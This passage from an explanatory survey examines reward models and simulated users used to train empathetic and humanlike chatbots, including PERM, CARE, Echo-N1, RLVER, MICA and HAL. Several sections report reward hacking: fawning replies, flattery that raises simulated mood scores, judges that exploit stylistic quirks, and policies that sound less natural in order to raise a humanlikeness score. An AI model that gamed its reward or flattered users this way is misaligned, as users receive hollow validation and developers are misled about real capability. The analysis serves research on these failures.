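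The bystander and reception judges have partly conflicting criteria. A reply loses points under the bystander prompt for relying on assumptions about the user's emotions, but it can earn one of the top two scores under the reception prompt only by addressing a need the user has not stated. Guessing at unstated needs is also risky. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a stay-at-home mother writes that her baby is asleep and the house is peaceful and quiet. The untrained model calls this wonderful, while the trained model writes four paragraphs in which it describes such moments as "a little bittersweet", assures her that she deserves the peace and suggests a candle or a book.

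Wang and colleagues prefer the second reply because a *rare* quiet moment implies that Emily is worn out. But the word "rare" comes from the description of the situation, which a deployed chatbot would not normally have. Emily didn't say she was tired, and she may simply have been happy.

### How well PERM worked

Wang and colleagues used PERM as the reward model to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 3,000 opening messages from EmpatheticDialogues, and the model's overall score on EQ-Bench3 rose from 60.1 to 66.6. Training it with a general-purpose reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, instead raised the score to 62.3. PERM also raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 53.8 to 63.3, but the stronger Qwen3-4B-Instruct improved only from 83.1 to 85.7.

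Language models supply both the training reward and the test scores, so some of the gain could reflect preferences they share. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) retested PERM on the same 7B model with three newer judges. The EQ-Bench3 score rose from 42.5 to 49.1 under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 43.4 to 47.1 under Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 32.1 to 34.9 under GPT-5.5, so the improvement does not depend on a single judge. On two multi-turn tests, PERM gained less than 2 points in three comparisons and fell below the untrained model in the other three, as might be expected of a policy trained only on opening messages.

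Wang and colleagues also asked 68 people to compare pairs of replies and choose which showed better understanding of and care for the user's emotions, and which better resolved the situation. On EQ-Bench3 scenarios, participants preferred PERM's replies to the untrained model's for empathy 68.8% of the time. They preferred PERM's replies to those of the model trained with the general reward model 66.7% of the time for empathy (95% confidence interval ±9.7 points) and 72.2% of the time for resolving the situation (±9.3 points).

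On scenarios from EmpatheticDialogues, which resemble the conversations PERM had trained on, PERM beat the untrained model 62.5% of the time (±9.7) both for empathy and for resolving the situation. Against a model trained with the general reward model, it won 61.1% of the time for resolving the situation (±10.7). But it won 50.0% of the time for empathy (±10.3), so people found its replies no more empathetic than those of a model whose reward was not designed for empathy. The participants were outside readers rather than the users themselves.

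To find out which parts of the reward mattered, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time and retrained the policy:

| Training reward | Warmth | Humanlikeness | Practical emotional intelligence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 10.4 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 60.1 |
| Full PERM | 12.7 | 12.2 | 13.4 | 66.6 |
| Without resonation | 11.8 | 10.9 | 12.6 | 62.3 |
| Without expression | 12.1 | 12.3 | 13.6 | 66.2 |
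| Without reception | 11.7 | 11.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 |
| Without bystander | 13.1 | 12.0 | 12.5 | 64.9 |

Removing resonation had the largest effect, eliminating 4.3 of the 6.5 points that PERM had gained, even though the resonation judge never scores the reply. Removing expression lowered the score by only 0.4 points. That difference could easily be chance, since PERM's EQ-Bench3 scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 2.6 points across three random seeds in Huang and colleagues' retest.

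Removing the bystander raised warmth from 12.7 to 13.1 but lowered practical emotional intelligence, which measures how well a reply balances emotional understanding with useful guidance, from 13.4 to 12.5. Wang and colleagues report that the policy began to write fawning replies that did not solve the user's problem. The overall score was 66.2 with a penalty weight of 0.1, 66.6 with 0.5 and 66.4 with 1.0, so including a bystander appears to matter more than tuning the weight.

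### Criteria that change from turn to turn

PERM applies the same criteria whether a user has just broken down in tears or is asking what to do next. Huang and colleagues propose a reward called CARE that adjusts the criteria to the conversation. At each turn, a trained 8B model writes a new rubric for the conversation so far. The rubric weights cognitive empathy, affective empathy and proactive empathy (helping the user feel able to move forward) and lists specific criteria under each. A second language model scores every candidate reply on those criteria, and the reward is the weighted average of the scores.

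Suppose a comforting reply scores 0.5 for cognitive, 0.9 for affective and 0.2 for proactive empathy, while a reply that offers a plan scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9. Early in the conversation, the weights might be 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so the comforting reply totals 0.71 and the plan 0.51. If the weights later shift to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the comforting reply totals 0.43 and the plan 0.71.

The model that writes the rubrics was trained first on 1,500 example rubrics and then on 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared. In the second stage, it was rewarded when its rubric scored the preferred reply higher, with a bonus when the rubric gave the most weight to the kind of support most common in that reply.

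The clearest evidence for CARE comes from using it to replace the reward in RLVER, an existing method that trains a chatbot in conversations with a simulated user. EQ-Bench3 scores rose from 44.2 to 55.9 under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 44.0 to 59.6 under Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 32.0 to 37.7 under GPT-5.5. These gains are larger than PERM's, although PERM did not train on whole conversations. CARE's weakness is its reliance on the weights. If the rubric writer misreads the conversation, CARE rewards the wrong reply. A weighted average also lets a high score on one kind of empathy make up for a very low score on another, which PERM's harmonic mean largely prevents.

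### Echo-N1's empathy judge

Zhang and colleagues train a generative reward model that adapts to the user through its own reasoning instead of a written rubric. The model takes the conversation, the policy's reply and a reference answer. It first infers a profile of the user from the conversation, including what they need at that moment, and then decides which of the two replies suits that profile better. For instance, if a user nervous about a presentation has brushed off two earlier suggestions, the model might infer that they want company more than advice, and reject a reply that offers a rehearsal plan.

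The reward is binary:

reward = 1 if P(policy's reply is ideal) > P(reference answer is ideal), and 0 otherwise.

Each P is the judge's estimate of the probability that the reply is one of the ideal empathetic replies for that user and conversation.

A reply that narrowly beats the reference earns the same reward of 1 as an outstanding reply, so the quality of the reference determines how good the policy's replies must be. When describing their data, Zhang and colleagues say that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the references and that they chose ones graded 3 out of 5, but when describing the reward, they call the references high-scoring. If the first description is right, the policy can earn full reward for replies only slightly better than mediocre. They did remove conversations in which the policy already beat the reference consistently, which leaves the harder cases.

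The other weak point is the inferred profile, since a mistake there can reverse the verdict however careful the rest of the reasoning is.

### Training the judge, and keeping it honest

Zhang and colleagues trained the judge in two stages, using a small model to prepare the data for a larger one. They first trained Qwen3-8B on a starting set of examples, then by reinforcement learning with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Because language models often favour a reply for its position, the team tested whether swapping the two replies changed the verdict. The 8B judge then generated many judgements. The team discarded those with flawed logic or the wrong verdict and made the rest into a new training set, with some human review and light editing by AI.

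In the second stage, the larger Qwen3-32B was trained on that set, which contained only the best of the 8B model's judgements and so gave it better examples than the 8B model typically produced. It then went through its own round of DAPO, with a prompt to review its reasoning before giving a verdict. The finished judge matched 93% of held-out labels, but far fewer when another model had written the replies.

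A judge trained by reinforcement learning can hack its reward too. It has only two replies to choose from, so a judge that guesses is right about half the time, and one that has noticed some superficial difference between good and bad examples will do better still. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues multiply two terms:

judge's reward = reasoning quality × outcome.

The reward is an outcome score multiplied by a reasoning score. The outcome score is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The reasoning score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how many of the key reasoning steps the judge covers and whether it follows its instructions. A correct verdict with a reasoning score of 0.6 therefore earns 0.6. A correct guess with no relevant reasoning earns close to 0, and a wrong verdict earns 0 however good the reasoning is. If the two scores were added instead, a wrong verdict with excellent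 reasoning would earn about 1 point out of a possible 2.

Zhang and colleagues tested the term by training a judge without it. That judge's reward soon levelled off, and its accuracy on held-out examples then declined. The team found fragile logic and a reliance on stylistic quirks in its output. With the term, accuracy kept improving throughout training.

It is unclear whether the same term enters the chatbot's reward. Zhang and colleagues use the symbol R_empathy for the multiplied reward and again in the formula for the chatbot's total reward, R_empathy + R_humanlike. Taken literally, this makes the chatbot's reward depend partly on the quality of some reasoning, but the formula does not specify whether that reasoning is the judge's or the chatbot's. Other passages suggest a simpler arrangement, in which the multiplied form is a way to train generative reward models and the chatbot earns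 +1 only when its reply beats the reference. On that reading, the term applies only while the judge is being trained, and the chatbot later receives full reward for a win even if the judge reached that verdict through bad reasoning.

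## Simulated users whose mood is the reward

Echo-N1's judge has to infer what a user needs, and PERM's reception judge has to estimate how a reply would feel to the user. Both score only a single reply. A training program can instead continue the conversation, with a second language model playing the user, and reward the policy according to the simulated user's final mood. Because a script sets the user's needs in advance, the score can be based on those needs without having to infer them. It can also reflect effects that appear only several turns later.

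*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way. Its simulated users come from SAGE, a framework that many of the same researchers had built to test chatbots.

### One conversation in RLVER

Before a conversation starts, a language model writes the simulated user's script, which has four parts:

- The *persona* covers the user's age, job, hobbies, habits and way of speaking.
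- The *background* is a detailed account of what has happened to them. It also describes which kinds of reply will raise or lower their mood.
- The *goal* is to have a heart-to-heart talk about it.
- The *hidden intention* is what they really want from the talk. There are eight of these, including sincere praise for specific things they did, advice that works, and someone to listen while they vent.

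Each turn then goes as follows:

1. The policy replies to the user's last message. In one version of the training, it writes out its thinking first.
2. The simulator analyses what the reply is trying to express, whether it fits the goal and the hidden intention, and how the character feels about it. It then outputs a mood change between −10 and +10.
3. The program adds that change to the user's mood, which runs from 0 to 100.
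4. The simulator writes the user's next message to suit the persona and the new mood. The message may hint at the hidden intention but must not reveal it.

The conversation ends when the mood reaches 100 or 0, or after a fixed number of turns (eight in the listed training settings). The reward is the final mood divided by 100.

Suppose a simulated user who is nervous about a presentation starts with a mood score of 50 and secretly wants praise for something specific. The policy suggests a rehearsal plan, and the score drops to 45. The user answers that they have rehearsed plenty and rebuilt half the slides last night. The policy says that rebuilding them under that pressure took real discipline, and the score rises to 54. If the conversation ended there, the reward would be 0.54. If the user's hidden intention had been to get practical advice, the rehearsal plan might have been the better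 reply.

### How far the reward is verifiable

RLVER stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards. The term "verifiable" comes from mathematics and coding, where a program can check an answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues argue that a learned reward model is opaque and easy for a policy to exploit, whereas each mood change in SAGE follows from written reasoning about the persona, the history and the goal. They also expect a wide range of simulated users to make exploitation harder, since no single habit pleases all of them. As evidence that SAGE is accurate, they cite strong correlations between its scores and both the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a psychological questionnaire, and ratings of empathy in individual replies.

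The written reasoning is an advantage over a scalar reward model because a developer can read why the mood fell by 5 and compare the explanation with the script. But there is no outside fact to show whether the change should have been −5 or −2. A language model chose the number, and another model might have chosen differently. A program can verify only that the changes were added up and divided by 100 correctly.

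The simulator is in effect a judge prompted to play a user. It avoids the errors a reward model picks up from a small or biased set of preference pairs, but its scores depend on assumptions about what makes people feel better. The reward is better described as "auditable" than "verifiable", because comparing the simulator's reasoning with the script can show whether it followed its instructions but not whether the script is right about people.

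The scripts also determine what the policy learns. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user wants to hear that they were not at fault, so flattery can raise the score.

### A large gain on one test and a small one on another

Wang, Ma and colleagues evaluated the policy on the Sentient Benchmark, where the score is the average final mood of SAGE's simulated users over 100 new scenarios. The untrained model scored 13.3, and 76% of its conversations ended with a mood below 10. After training with PPO and a written thinking step, it scored 79.2, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82.4, and 9% of conversations ended below 10. Without the thinking step, PPO reached 61.7. GRPO reached 72.0 with thinking and 68.3 without. The best policy's scores on two other tests changed little, falling from 77.8 to 76.6 in mathematics and rising from 26.7 to 28.0 in coding.

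However, DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing, and both used the same eight hidden intentions. The policy may have learned what people in distress need or what DeepSeek-V3 rewards when it plays them.

The score depends partly on how strict the simulated user is. Wang, Ma and colleagues built a stricter simulator whose users reveal less about their needs and respond positively to 33% of support strategies, compared with 52% for the standard version. The policy that had scored 79.2 scored 59.6 with these users, still far above the untrained model's score with the standard users.

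Training on the stricter users did not help. A policy trained on them scored 44.7 with those users and 66.4 with the standard ones. Without written thinking, the scores were 25.9 and 19.8. Wang, Ma and colleagues suggest that a weak policy rarely earns a positive reaction from a strict user, so it has few successes to learn from.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran the released RLVER model on EQ-Bench3, a test of difficult social situations. It scored 61.8, compared with 60.1 for the untrained model. Their own method, PERM, raised the same untrained model's score by 6.5 points. The untrained model scored 61.6 when they ran it eight times and kept the best score. Huang and colleagues used three newer judges and also found that RLVER scored within 2 points of the untrained 7B model. No difference exceeded the standard deviation of RLVER's score.

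The Sentient Benchmark adds up a simulated user's reactions over a conversation, so a moderate improvement in each reply can turn a very low score into a high one. If the user's mood starts at 50, eight replies that change it by −5 on average would take it to 10, while eight that average +4 would take it to 82. EQ-Bench3 instead combines a judge's marks for qualities such as insight and warmth. A gain of 65.9 points on the Sentient Benchmark and 1.7 on EQ-Bench3 therefore doesn't mean that 97% of the improvement was illusory.

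The contrast does show that most of RLVER's improvement did not appear in a different kind of test with a different judge. PERM's result indicates that EQ-Bench3 can detect improvement in this base model, although PERM's written criteria also resemble the test's more closely. It remains unclear how much of RLVER's gain is skill with people and how much is skill with its simulator.

### Rewarding the change instead of the position

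RLVER also gives a whole conversation one reward. If a conversation ends with a mood of 80 after eight replies, the reward doesn't show which replies helped most or which one nearly ended the conversation. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scores every turn instead.

Their training environment is an adaptation of *EMPA* (2026), a test in which one language model plays the user and another judges each reply. EMPA represents the user's unmet needs as three numbers, for cognitive, affective and proactive empathy, the same three kinds that CARE's rubrics weight. The judge estimates how each reply changes the three numbers. If they are x, y and z, the user's distance from having every need met is

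distance = √(x² + y² + z²).

One possible reward is the distance after each reply, with a smaller distance counting as better. But that distance depends mostly on earlier replies. A poor reply late in a successful conversation would look good, and an excellent reply that starts to rescue a failing one would look bad. MICA therefore rewards the change:

reward = distance before the reply − distance after it.

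Here are two invented conversations with the same nervous presenter, who mainly needs comfort. Higher numbers mean greater unmet need.

| Conversation | Reply | Needs afterwards (cognitive, affective, proactive) | Distance | Reward for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Start | 3, 12, 4 | 13 | |
| | Comforts the user | 2, 6, 3 | 7 | +6 |
| | Lectures them about preparation | 4, 7, 4 | 9 | −2 |
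| B | Start | 3, 12, 4 | 13 | |
| | Analyses why people fear presentations | 2, 14, 5 | 15 | −2 |
| | Comforts the user | 2, 9, 6 | 11 | +4 |

Scoring each reply by distance alone ranks the lecture in conversation A (9) above the comforting second reply in conversation B (11). Scoring by the change in distance reverses that order, giving the lecture −2 and the comforting reply +4. The conversation that ended better still gets the higher total, since the changes add up to 13 − 9 = 4 in A and 13 − 11 = 2 in B.

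If GRPO used only those totals, it would give both replies in A an advantage of +1 and both in B an advantage of −1. Training would then make the lecture in A more likely and the comfort in B less likely.

A question that feels uncomfortable now may lead to a breakthrough later, so MICA looks beyond the immediate change and also calculates each reply's *return*, its own reward plus all later ones, with each further turn counting 5% less than the one before. The first reply in A has a return of 6 + 0.95 × (−2) = 4.1, and the first reply in B has −2 + 0.95 × 4 = 1.8.

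MICA turns these into advantages by averaging the results of two comparisons. The first compares returns between replies at the same turn, and the second compares immediate rewards across all turns and conversations in the group. With only A and B in the group, the advantages are +1.13 and −0.99 for A's replies, and −0.99 and +0.85 for B's. Training now encourages both comforting replies and discourages the other two.

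Comparing replies at the same turn is still imperfect because the conversations diverge after the first exchange. The second replies in A and B answer different messages from a user in different moods. Starting several new conversations from every turn would make the comparison fair, but the number of conversations would grow exponentially with the number of turns.

### What MICA's gains rest on

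MICA raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's EMPA score from 15.7 to 58.2, and the number of test cases it passed rose from none to an average of 8.7 out of 30. GRPO with the same rewards summed over each conversation reached only 28.2. A simpler method that also used each turn's reward separately reached 50.3, so most of MICA's advantage over GRPO seems to come from rewarding each reply separately. Rewarding the change also worked better than rewarding the distance on all three of Zhang and colleagues' tests.

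MICA depends less on a particular judge than RLVER does on a particular simulator. To save money, Zhang and colleagues replaced the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro with the open Qwen3-235B for training, and the gains still appeared on EMPA. Training with two other judges gave scores of 56.8 and 59.5. The judges assigned different amounts of reward but largely agreed on the direction each reply moved the user.

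That rules out some quirks of a single model, but all three judges used EMPA's scheme. On EQ-Bench, an emotional intelligence test that doesn't use it, the 7B model improved only from 54.5 to 55.8. Huang and colleagues also compared how the trained chatbots supported users. MICA's mostly paraphrased what users said and varied little from one emotion to another, while RLVER's gave more advice and validation and offered help more often.

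Both systems define success as a perfect end state, with a mood of 100 in RLVER and no unmet needs in MICA. Someone whose friend has just died may never reach that state, however good the replies are. *EIBench* (2026) instead sets a realistic good outcome for each of its 2,222 scenarios, and tracks the relationship between the two speakers as well as the user's emotions.

### Choosing which reactions to learn from

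Replies can be compared fairly if the program looks only one turn ahead. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) do this in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, for a chatbot that helps users complete practical tasks. They sample several replies to the same message and have a simulated user react to each. A positive emotion counts as +1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1. They then subtract the group's mean from each value and divide by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, and call the result the *emotion advantage*. For example, three replies that leave the user satisfied, neutral and dissatisfied get +1.22, 0 and −1.22.

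The program then continues the conversation with one of the replies, chosen at random, so the number of conversations doesn't multiply. However, the emotion advantage doesn't account for anything that happens after the user's next message. Feng and colleagues add a separate reward for completing the task, which gives the policy an incentive to plan ahead, but emotional support has no task whose completion can be checked this way.

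Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Listening to the Echo*, are more selective about which turns they train on. Many turns in support conversations contain only stock phrases such as "I'm sorry to hear that", and repeated training on them can teach a policy to rely on such phrases. So GPT-4o reads each finished conversation and picks the turns where a reply made a difference to the user. At those turns, a simulated user reacts to several new replies. A generative reward model ranks the replies by the reactions and writes a criticism of each. The policy learns from the ranking and the criticism of the worst reply.

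The method modestly raised Qwen2.5-7B's overall score on EmoHarbor, a test that uses simulated users and a 1-to-5 scale, from 2.10 to 2.27, while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 2.02. With the method, the model's score for improving users' moods rose only from 1.21 to 1.26.

### Hostile users

SAGE's standard users want help and respond when they get it. *Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested RLVER's models on six adversarial conversation patterns built around behaviour such as gaslighting, escalation and pressure for unconditional validation. The test comprised 480 conversations with trained and untrained models. The RLVER model trained with PPO and written thinking averaged a final score of 0.963, compared with 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size, and none of its conversations collapsed. It also detected hidden intentions 47% more often.

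A second measure, the Emotional Consistency Score, assesses how well a model tracks a user's emotional state, separately from how well it improves that state. RLVER did not score significantly differently from the untrained 7B model (p = 0.65), although it had become better at raising the simulated user's mood. S K and colleagues caution that this describes behaviour with one family of simulators and is not evidence about the model's internal understanding.

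Their hostile users may not have been hard to please. The untrained model earned 0.761 from them, while Wang, Ma and colleagues' untrained 7B model scored 13.3 out of 100 with supposedly cooperative users. Either the hostile simulator scores far more generously or the two final scores measure different things. Either way, the score of 0.963 is weak evidence of how RLVER would cope with a hostile person.

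### Users who are hard to help

A user can also be difficult without attacking the chatbot. Heo, Jin and Jo (2026), in *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*, criticise existing simulators for portraying people who seek help as overly cooperative. To find out what the difficult ones do, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, asked eight experienced counsellors to play such clients in conversations with Chinese support chatbots. Six kinds of behaviour emerged:

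- signs of serious risk
- minimal or vague answers
- rejection of support
- withholding of important information
- unstable or intense emotions
- rigid, highly negative thinking

Yang and colleagues built a simulator for all of these except signs of risk, which they left out because of language models' safety controls. Its prompt sets how much the user engages, resists and discloses, and a separate component updates the user's emotions. At each turn, there is a 30% chance that this component must worsen the user's emotional state, whatever the chatbot has said. This rule is reasonable for a stress test, but a training reward based on the simulated emotions would often penalise good replies.

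The evaluation covered 17 chatbots on 50 cases, each with both an ordinary simulated user and a difficult one, and a language model rated the conversations from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4 did best overall with the difficult users, but its rating for improving the user's mood was 69% lower than with ordinary users, falling from about 4.9 to 1.52. Its rating for engagement fell by 63%, from about 4.9 to 1.82. The ratings with ordinary users were so close to the maximum that they left almost no room to distinguish a good chatbot from an excellent one.

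Several specialised support chatbots scored the minimum of 1.00 for mood improvement. One of them, EmoLLM, kept suggesting communication, patience and relaxation after the user called such advice impractical. Yang and colleagues did not test RLVER or MICA, so it is not known whether training on a simulated user's mood would have helped.

Difficult users did help when models were trained by imitation. GPT-5.4 wrote 1,000 conversations with ordinary users and 1,000 with difficult ones, and Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on each set and on a mixture. In conversations with difficult users, the model's rating for adapting its strategy rose from 1.28 to 2.14 after training on the ordinary set, 2.50 on the difficult set and 2.62 on the mixture. Its mood improvement rating rose from 1.10 to only 1.42 at best.

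RLVER's policy, by contrast, learned less from strict users than from standard ones, probably because it had to find good replies by trial and error and rarely received a useful reward, whereas Yang and colleagues' model could copy GPT-5.4's replies to difficult users.

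## Reward models that tell human replies from machine replies

The policy receives Echo-N1's second reward when a judge classifies its reply as human-written, regardless of what the user needs. Treating humanlikeness as a classification problem avoids the labelling difficulty that empathy poses, because developers already know whether a person or a machine wrote each training example, and nobody has to rate how human it sounds.

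### What the label measures

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes if a human judge, conversing by text, cannot reliably tell it from a person. Developers can turn the test into a reward by training a judge on replies from people and replies from language models. If the training data has equal numbers of each, the best possible judge would give

P(human) = h / (h + m),

where h is how often the human writers would give that reply in that conversation and m is how often the machines would.

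Suppose a user mentions that tomorrow's presentation is cancelled. People reply "lol lucky" 30 times in 10,000 and machines do so once, so the reward model gives that reply a 97% chance of being human. People also reply "That must be such a relief!" 30 times in 10,000, but machines do so 300 times, so it gets only 9%. The scores differ because machines write the second reply far more often than the first, while people write both equally often.

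The score therefore measures how much more a reply resembles the writing of one set of people than the output of one set of machines. The method does not require human writers. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) puts a teacher model in the person's place and rewards a student model when the teacher classifies the student's output as coming from the teacher's own type of model.

A reward model trained to tell human replies from machine replies rewards fluency, truth and kindness only as far as they help separate the two. Fluency can count against a reply, because people make typing errors and language models rarely do. People are also often wrong, so the method in *Right in the Right Way* (2026) rewards resemblance to human answers only when an answer passes a separate correctness check. No such check exists for a companion chatbot's small talk. A curt reply also scores well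 if the human writers were curt with each other.

### Echo-N1's two judges

Zhang and colleagues trained two humanlikeness judges, both of them generative reward models. The reward has the same form for both:

reward = 1 if P(human, reasoning | x) > P(machine, reasoning | x), and 0 otherwise.

The input x is only the policy's reply for the *context-free* judge, and the reply together with the earlier conversation for the *context-aware* judge. As written, the second formula omits the user's latest message, but this is probably a slip, because the judge would need that message to check whether the reply answers it. If a user writes that their dog has died and the policy replies "haha nice, what's for dinner?", the reply looks like a casual human sentence when judged alone, but the context-aware judge can detect that no one would say it in this conversation.

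The training data came in three kinds:

- *Isolated replies* have no conversation around them. They teach the judge the surface features of human and machine writing.
- *Replies in context* come from human-written conversations. In some of them, a language model has replaced the companion's last turn.
- *Shuffled contexts* come from swapping the last user messages of two conversations and leaving the replies where they were. "Congratulations, you earned it" might now follow "My grandmother died this morning".

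The shuffled examples change the meaning of the label "human" from "written by a person" to something closer to "what a person would write in answer to this message". A person may well have written the misplaced reply, so labelling it by authorship would train the judge to ignore the conversation. Zhang and colleagues want the judge to rely on coherence between turns, which implies that a misplaced reply should count as a failure even if a person wrote it.

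The human writers were annotators who chatted in pairs over four or five days. Editors then corrected their typing errors, removed verbal tics and sometimes reordered turns. They also rewrote robotic phrasing in the machine-generated conversations. If the judge's examples come from this edited corpus, the human ones are tidier than unedited human writing, and some of the machine ones were partly written by people.

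The team trained its own judges because prompted frontier models did no better than guessing. The prompt listed signs to look for, such as coherence, emotion that fits the context and a steady style, but most of these can be used as evidence for either a human or a machine writer. Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled a rambling passage that ended "you, you, you" as human-written with 95% confidence, on the grounds that the loss of control showed overflowing emotion.

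Zhang and colleagues used the context-aware judge for reinforcement learning after the context-free one led the policy to sound natural but neglect logic. Their formula adds the judge's verdict to the empathy reward, giving each reply a total of 0, 1 or 2. A stiff but empathetic reply therefore scores the same as a natural but unhelpful one. However, their description of the data suggests that they applied the empathy reward only to emotional conversations and the humanlikeness reward only to everyday chat. If so, the reward would not discourage stiff phrasing when a user is upset.

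### HAL: from Turing tests to sixteen traits

*HAL* (Hasan, Zhao and Hoque, 2026), short for Human Aligning LLMs, builds a score from a fixed list of what it counts as human. Neither of Echo-N1's judges gives developers such a list. HAL starts from 1,116 published Turing-test games. In each game, an investigator chats with a person and a machine, then decides which is which. Hasan and colleagues dropped games in which either conversation was shorter than 50 words, which left 557. The investigators had identified the human correctly in 54.58% of those, barely better than chance.

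The score takes four steps to build:

1. GPT-5 reads both conversations in a game, guesses which witness is human and gives three to five general reasons. This produced 2,735 reasons.
2. A clustering program groups similar reasons into 53 clusters, and a language model merges these into 32 distinct traits, such as "uses lowercase texting style".
3. GPT-5 reads each conversation separately and rates from 1 to 5 how strongly the witness shows each trait.
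4. A logistic regression learns a weight for each trait from the true identities of the witnesses.

The regression's output is a weighted sum:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b,

where each a is a rating, each w is the weight for that trait, and b is a constant. The predicted probability that the witness is human is 1 / (1 + exp(−score)), so a score of zero means even odds.

With all 32 traits, the regression classified 77.47% of conversations correctly in cross-validation, which tests it on conversations left out of the fitting. When Hasan and colleagues kept only the 16 traits with the largest weights, positive or negative, accuracy fell slightly, to 77.12%. GPT-5 had been right in 64.81% of games when it compared the two witnesses directly. It seems to be better at detecting features of a conversation than at identifying which of them indicate a person. The regression's accuracy may be slightly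 overstated, though, because the traits came from the same 557 games.

A fairer test used 146 conversations from a study of cancer communication, half with human patients and half with an AI patient. The human conversations averaged −1.66 and the AI ones −4.68, a gap of 3.02 (95% confidence interval 2.50 to 3.54). The AUC was 0.907, meaning a randomly chosen human conversation would outscore a randomly chosen AI one about 91% of the time.

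The AI patient ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model at the time, and there were only 13 human patients. The human patients also wrote shorter turns, averaging 20 words against 25, which matters because the regression gives brevity the largest weight. The ranking carried over to the new setting, but the cutoff of zero between human and machine did not. The average human patient scored −1.66, which corresponds to a 16% chance of being human, so the regression would classify that patient as a machine.

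### What the weights reward

The last column shows how much the score changes when a trait's rating rises from 2 to 5.

| Trait | Weight | Change from 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Brief, casual replies | 1.37 | +4.12 |
| Small typing errors and loose grammar | 0.71 | +2.12 |
| Lowercase texting style | 0.47 | +1.41 |
| Simple personal reasons for choices | 0.34 | +1.03 |
| Builds on the other person's message | 0.31 | +0.94 |
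| Sometimes impatient, ends the chat quickly | 0.26 | +0.77 |
| Admits not knowing | 0.12 | +0.37 |
| Stays on topic and steers the chat | −0.18 | −0.55 |
| Direct, concrete answers about self | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Slang and abbreviations | −0.22 | −0.66 |
| Emojis and playful spellings | −0.25 | −0.74 |
| Casual, playful humour | −0.31 | −0.94 |
| Refers to recent activity | −0.36 | −1.07 |
| Natural follow-up questions | −0.43 | −1.28 |
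| Niche cultural references | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| Natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 | −2.18 |

In the cancer study, a higher rating for brief, casual replies would be enough on its own to lift the average AI patient's score well above the human average. If that rating rose from 2 to 5 and nothing else changed, the score would go from −4.68 to −0.56.

Nine of the 16 traits lower the score, although GPT-5 proposed all of them as signs of a human. A conversation rated 5 on every trait would score about −0.5, so the reward model would classify it as more likely to come from a machine than a person. A policy could raise its score by phrasing things less naturally, joking less and asking fewer follow-up questions.

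Hasan and colleagues explain that the regression sets each weight by how well the trait separates the two groups in this dataset. Each weight also depends on the others, so natural phrasing may point to a machine among conversations that are equally brief and equally full of typing errors, even though it may well be more common in human conversations overall. The machines in a Turing test are also meant to pass as human, and may overdo the slang and jokes. A third possible cause is that GPT-5 guessed wrong in about a third of the games, so many of its reasons presumably describe the machine.

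This matters little if the score is only used to sort conversations like those in the games. But when the score is used as a reward, training pushes the chatbot toward every feature that raises it and away from every feature that lowers it.

### Training on the HAL score

To create training data, Hasan and colleagues invented 1,800 patients, each with a biography, a medical condition and a reason for seeing a doctor. A mix of eight language models wrote both sides of seven conversations for each patient, and GPT-5 rated them. The team then paired conversations about the same patient if their scores differed by at least half a standard deviation, and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They used the resulting 7,175 pairs to train seven models of 1 to 72 billion parameters with DPO. Because the data included no human-written conversations, these models learned from the most humanlike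 machine text available.

Scores rose for all seven models, with no clear link between model size and improvement. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the rating for brief, casual replies changed most. Ratings for brevity, follow-up questions, staying on topic and answering directly about oneself also narrowed to a small range. The last three have negative weights, so a policy scores higher by doing less of each.

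The team then recruited 69 people to play doctors. In each comparison, a participant chatted with two chatbots playing the same patient and said which seemed more human. Across 326 comparisons, HAL's version of the 14B model had a win rate of 61.78%, the base model 53.62% and GPT-4o-mini 34.29%. A "likely" preference counted as three quarters of a win and a tie as half.

These rates combine results against different opponents. Judging from the number of comparisons for each model, only about 108 matched HAL directly with its base model. With so few, the margin of error could be up to 9 points either way, so the evidence that HAL improved the model is at most suggestive. HAL's lead over GPT-4o-mini is much clearer, but the base model also led GPT-4o-mini.

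Participants also relied on many of the same surface cues as the score. Of the 55 who explained their choices, 22 mentioned brevity, 18 mentioned giveaways such as long dashes, and 11 mentioned imperfections such as filler words. So their votes are good evidence that the chatbot seems human in a short exchange, but weaker evidence that it talks like a person in other ways. The most common criterion was natural conversation, mentioned by 24, but the closest trait in HAL's list has the most negative weight.

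Sounding human did not reliably make the models more emotionally capable. On EQ-Bench3, the 8B model's score rose from 40.75 to 49.00, but the score of the 14B model that people had preferred fell from 54.65 to 52.25.

### Whether a readable score prevents gaming

Hasan and colleagues call HAL's transparency a practical safeguard against reward hacking, and it does help with diagnosis. A scalar reward model would have shown only that the score was rising, while HAL's ratings showed that brevity had changed most and that several traits had stopped varying. A developer can then reduce the weight on brevity, or remove the negative weight on natural phrasing, and train again.

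But the policy trains on the total, so being able to read its parts does not change which behaviour gets the highest reward. The maximum score is about 12, while the average human patient scores −1.66, so a policy can keep raising its reward long after it passes the human average. The score also rates each conversation separately. Some people are brief and others ramble, but a policy that is brief in every conversation is not penalised for the lack of variety.

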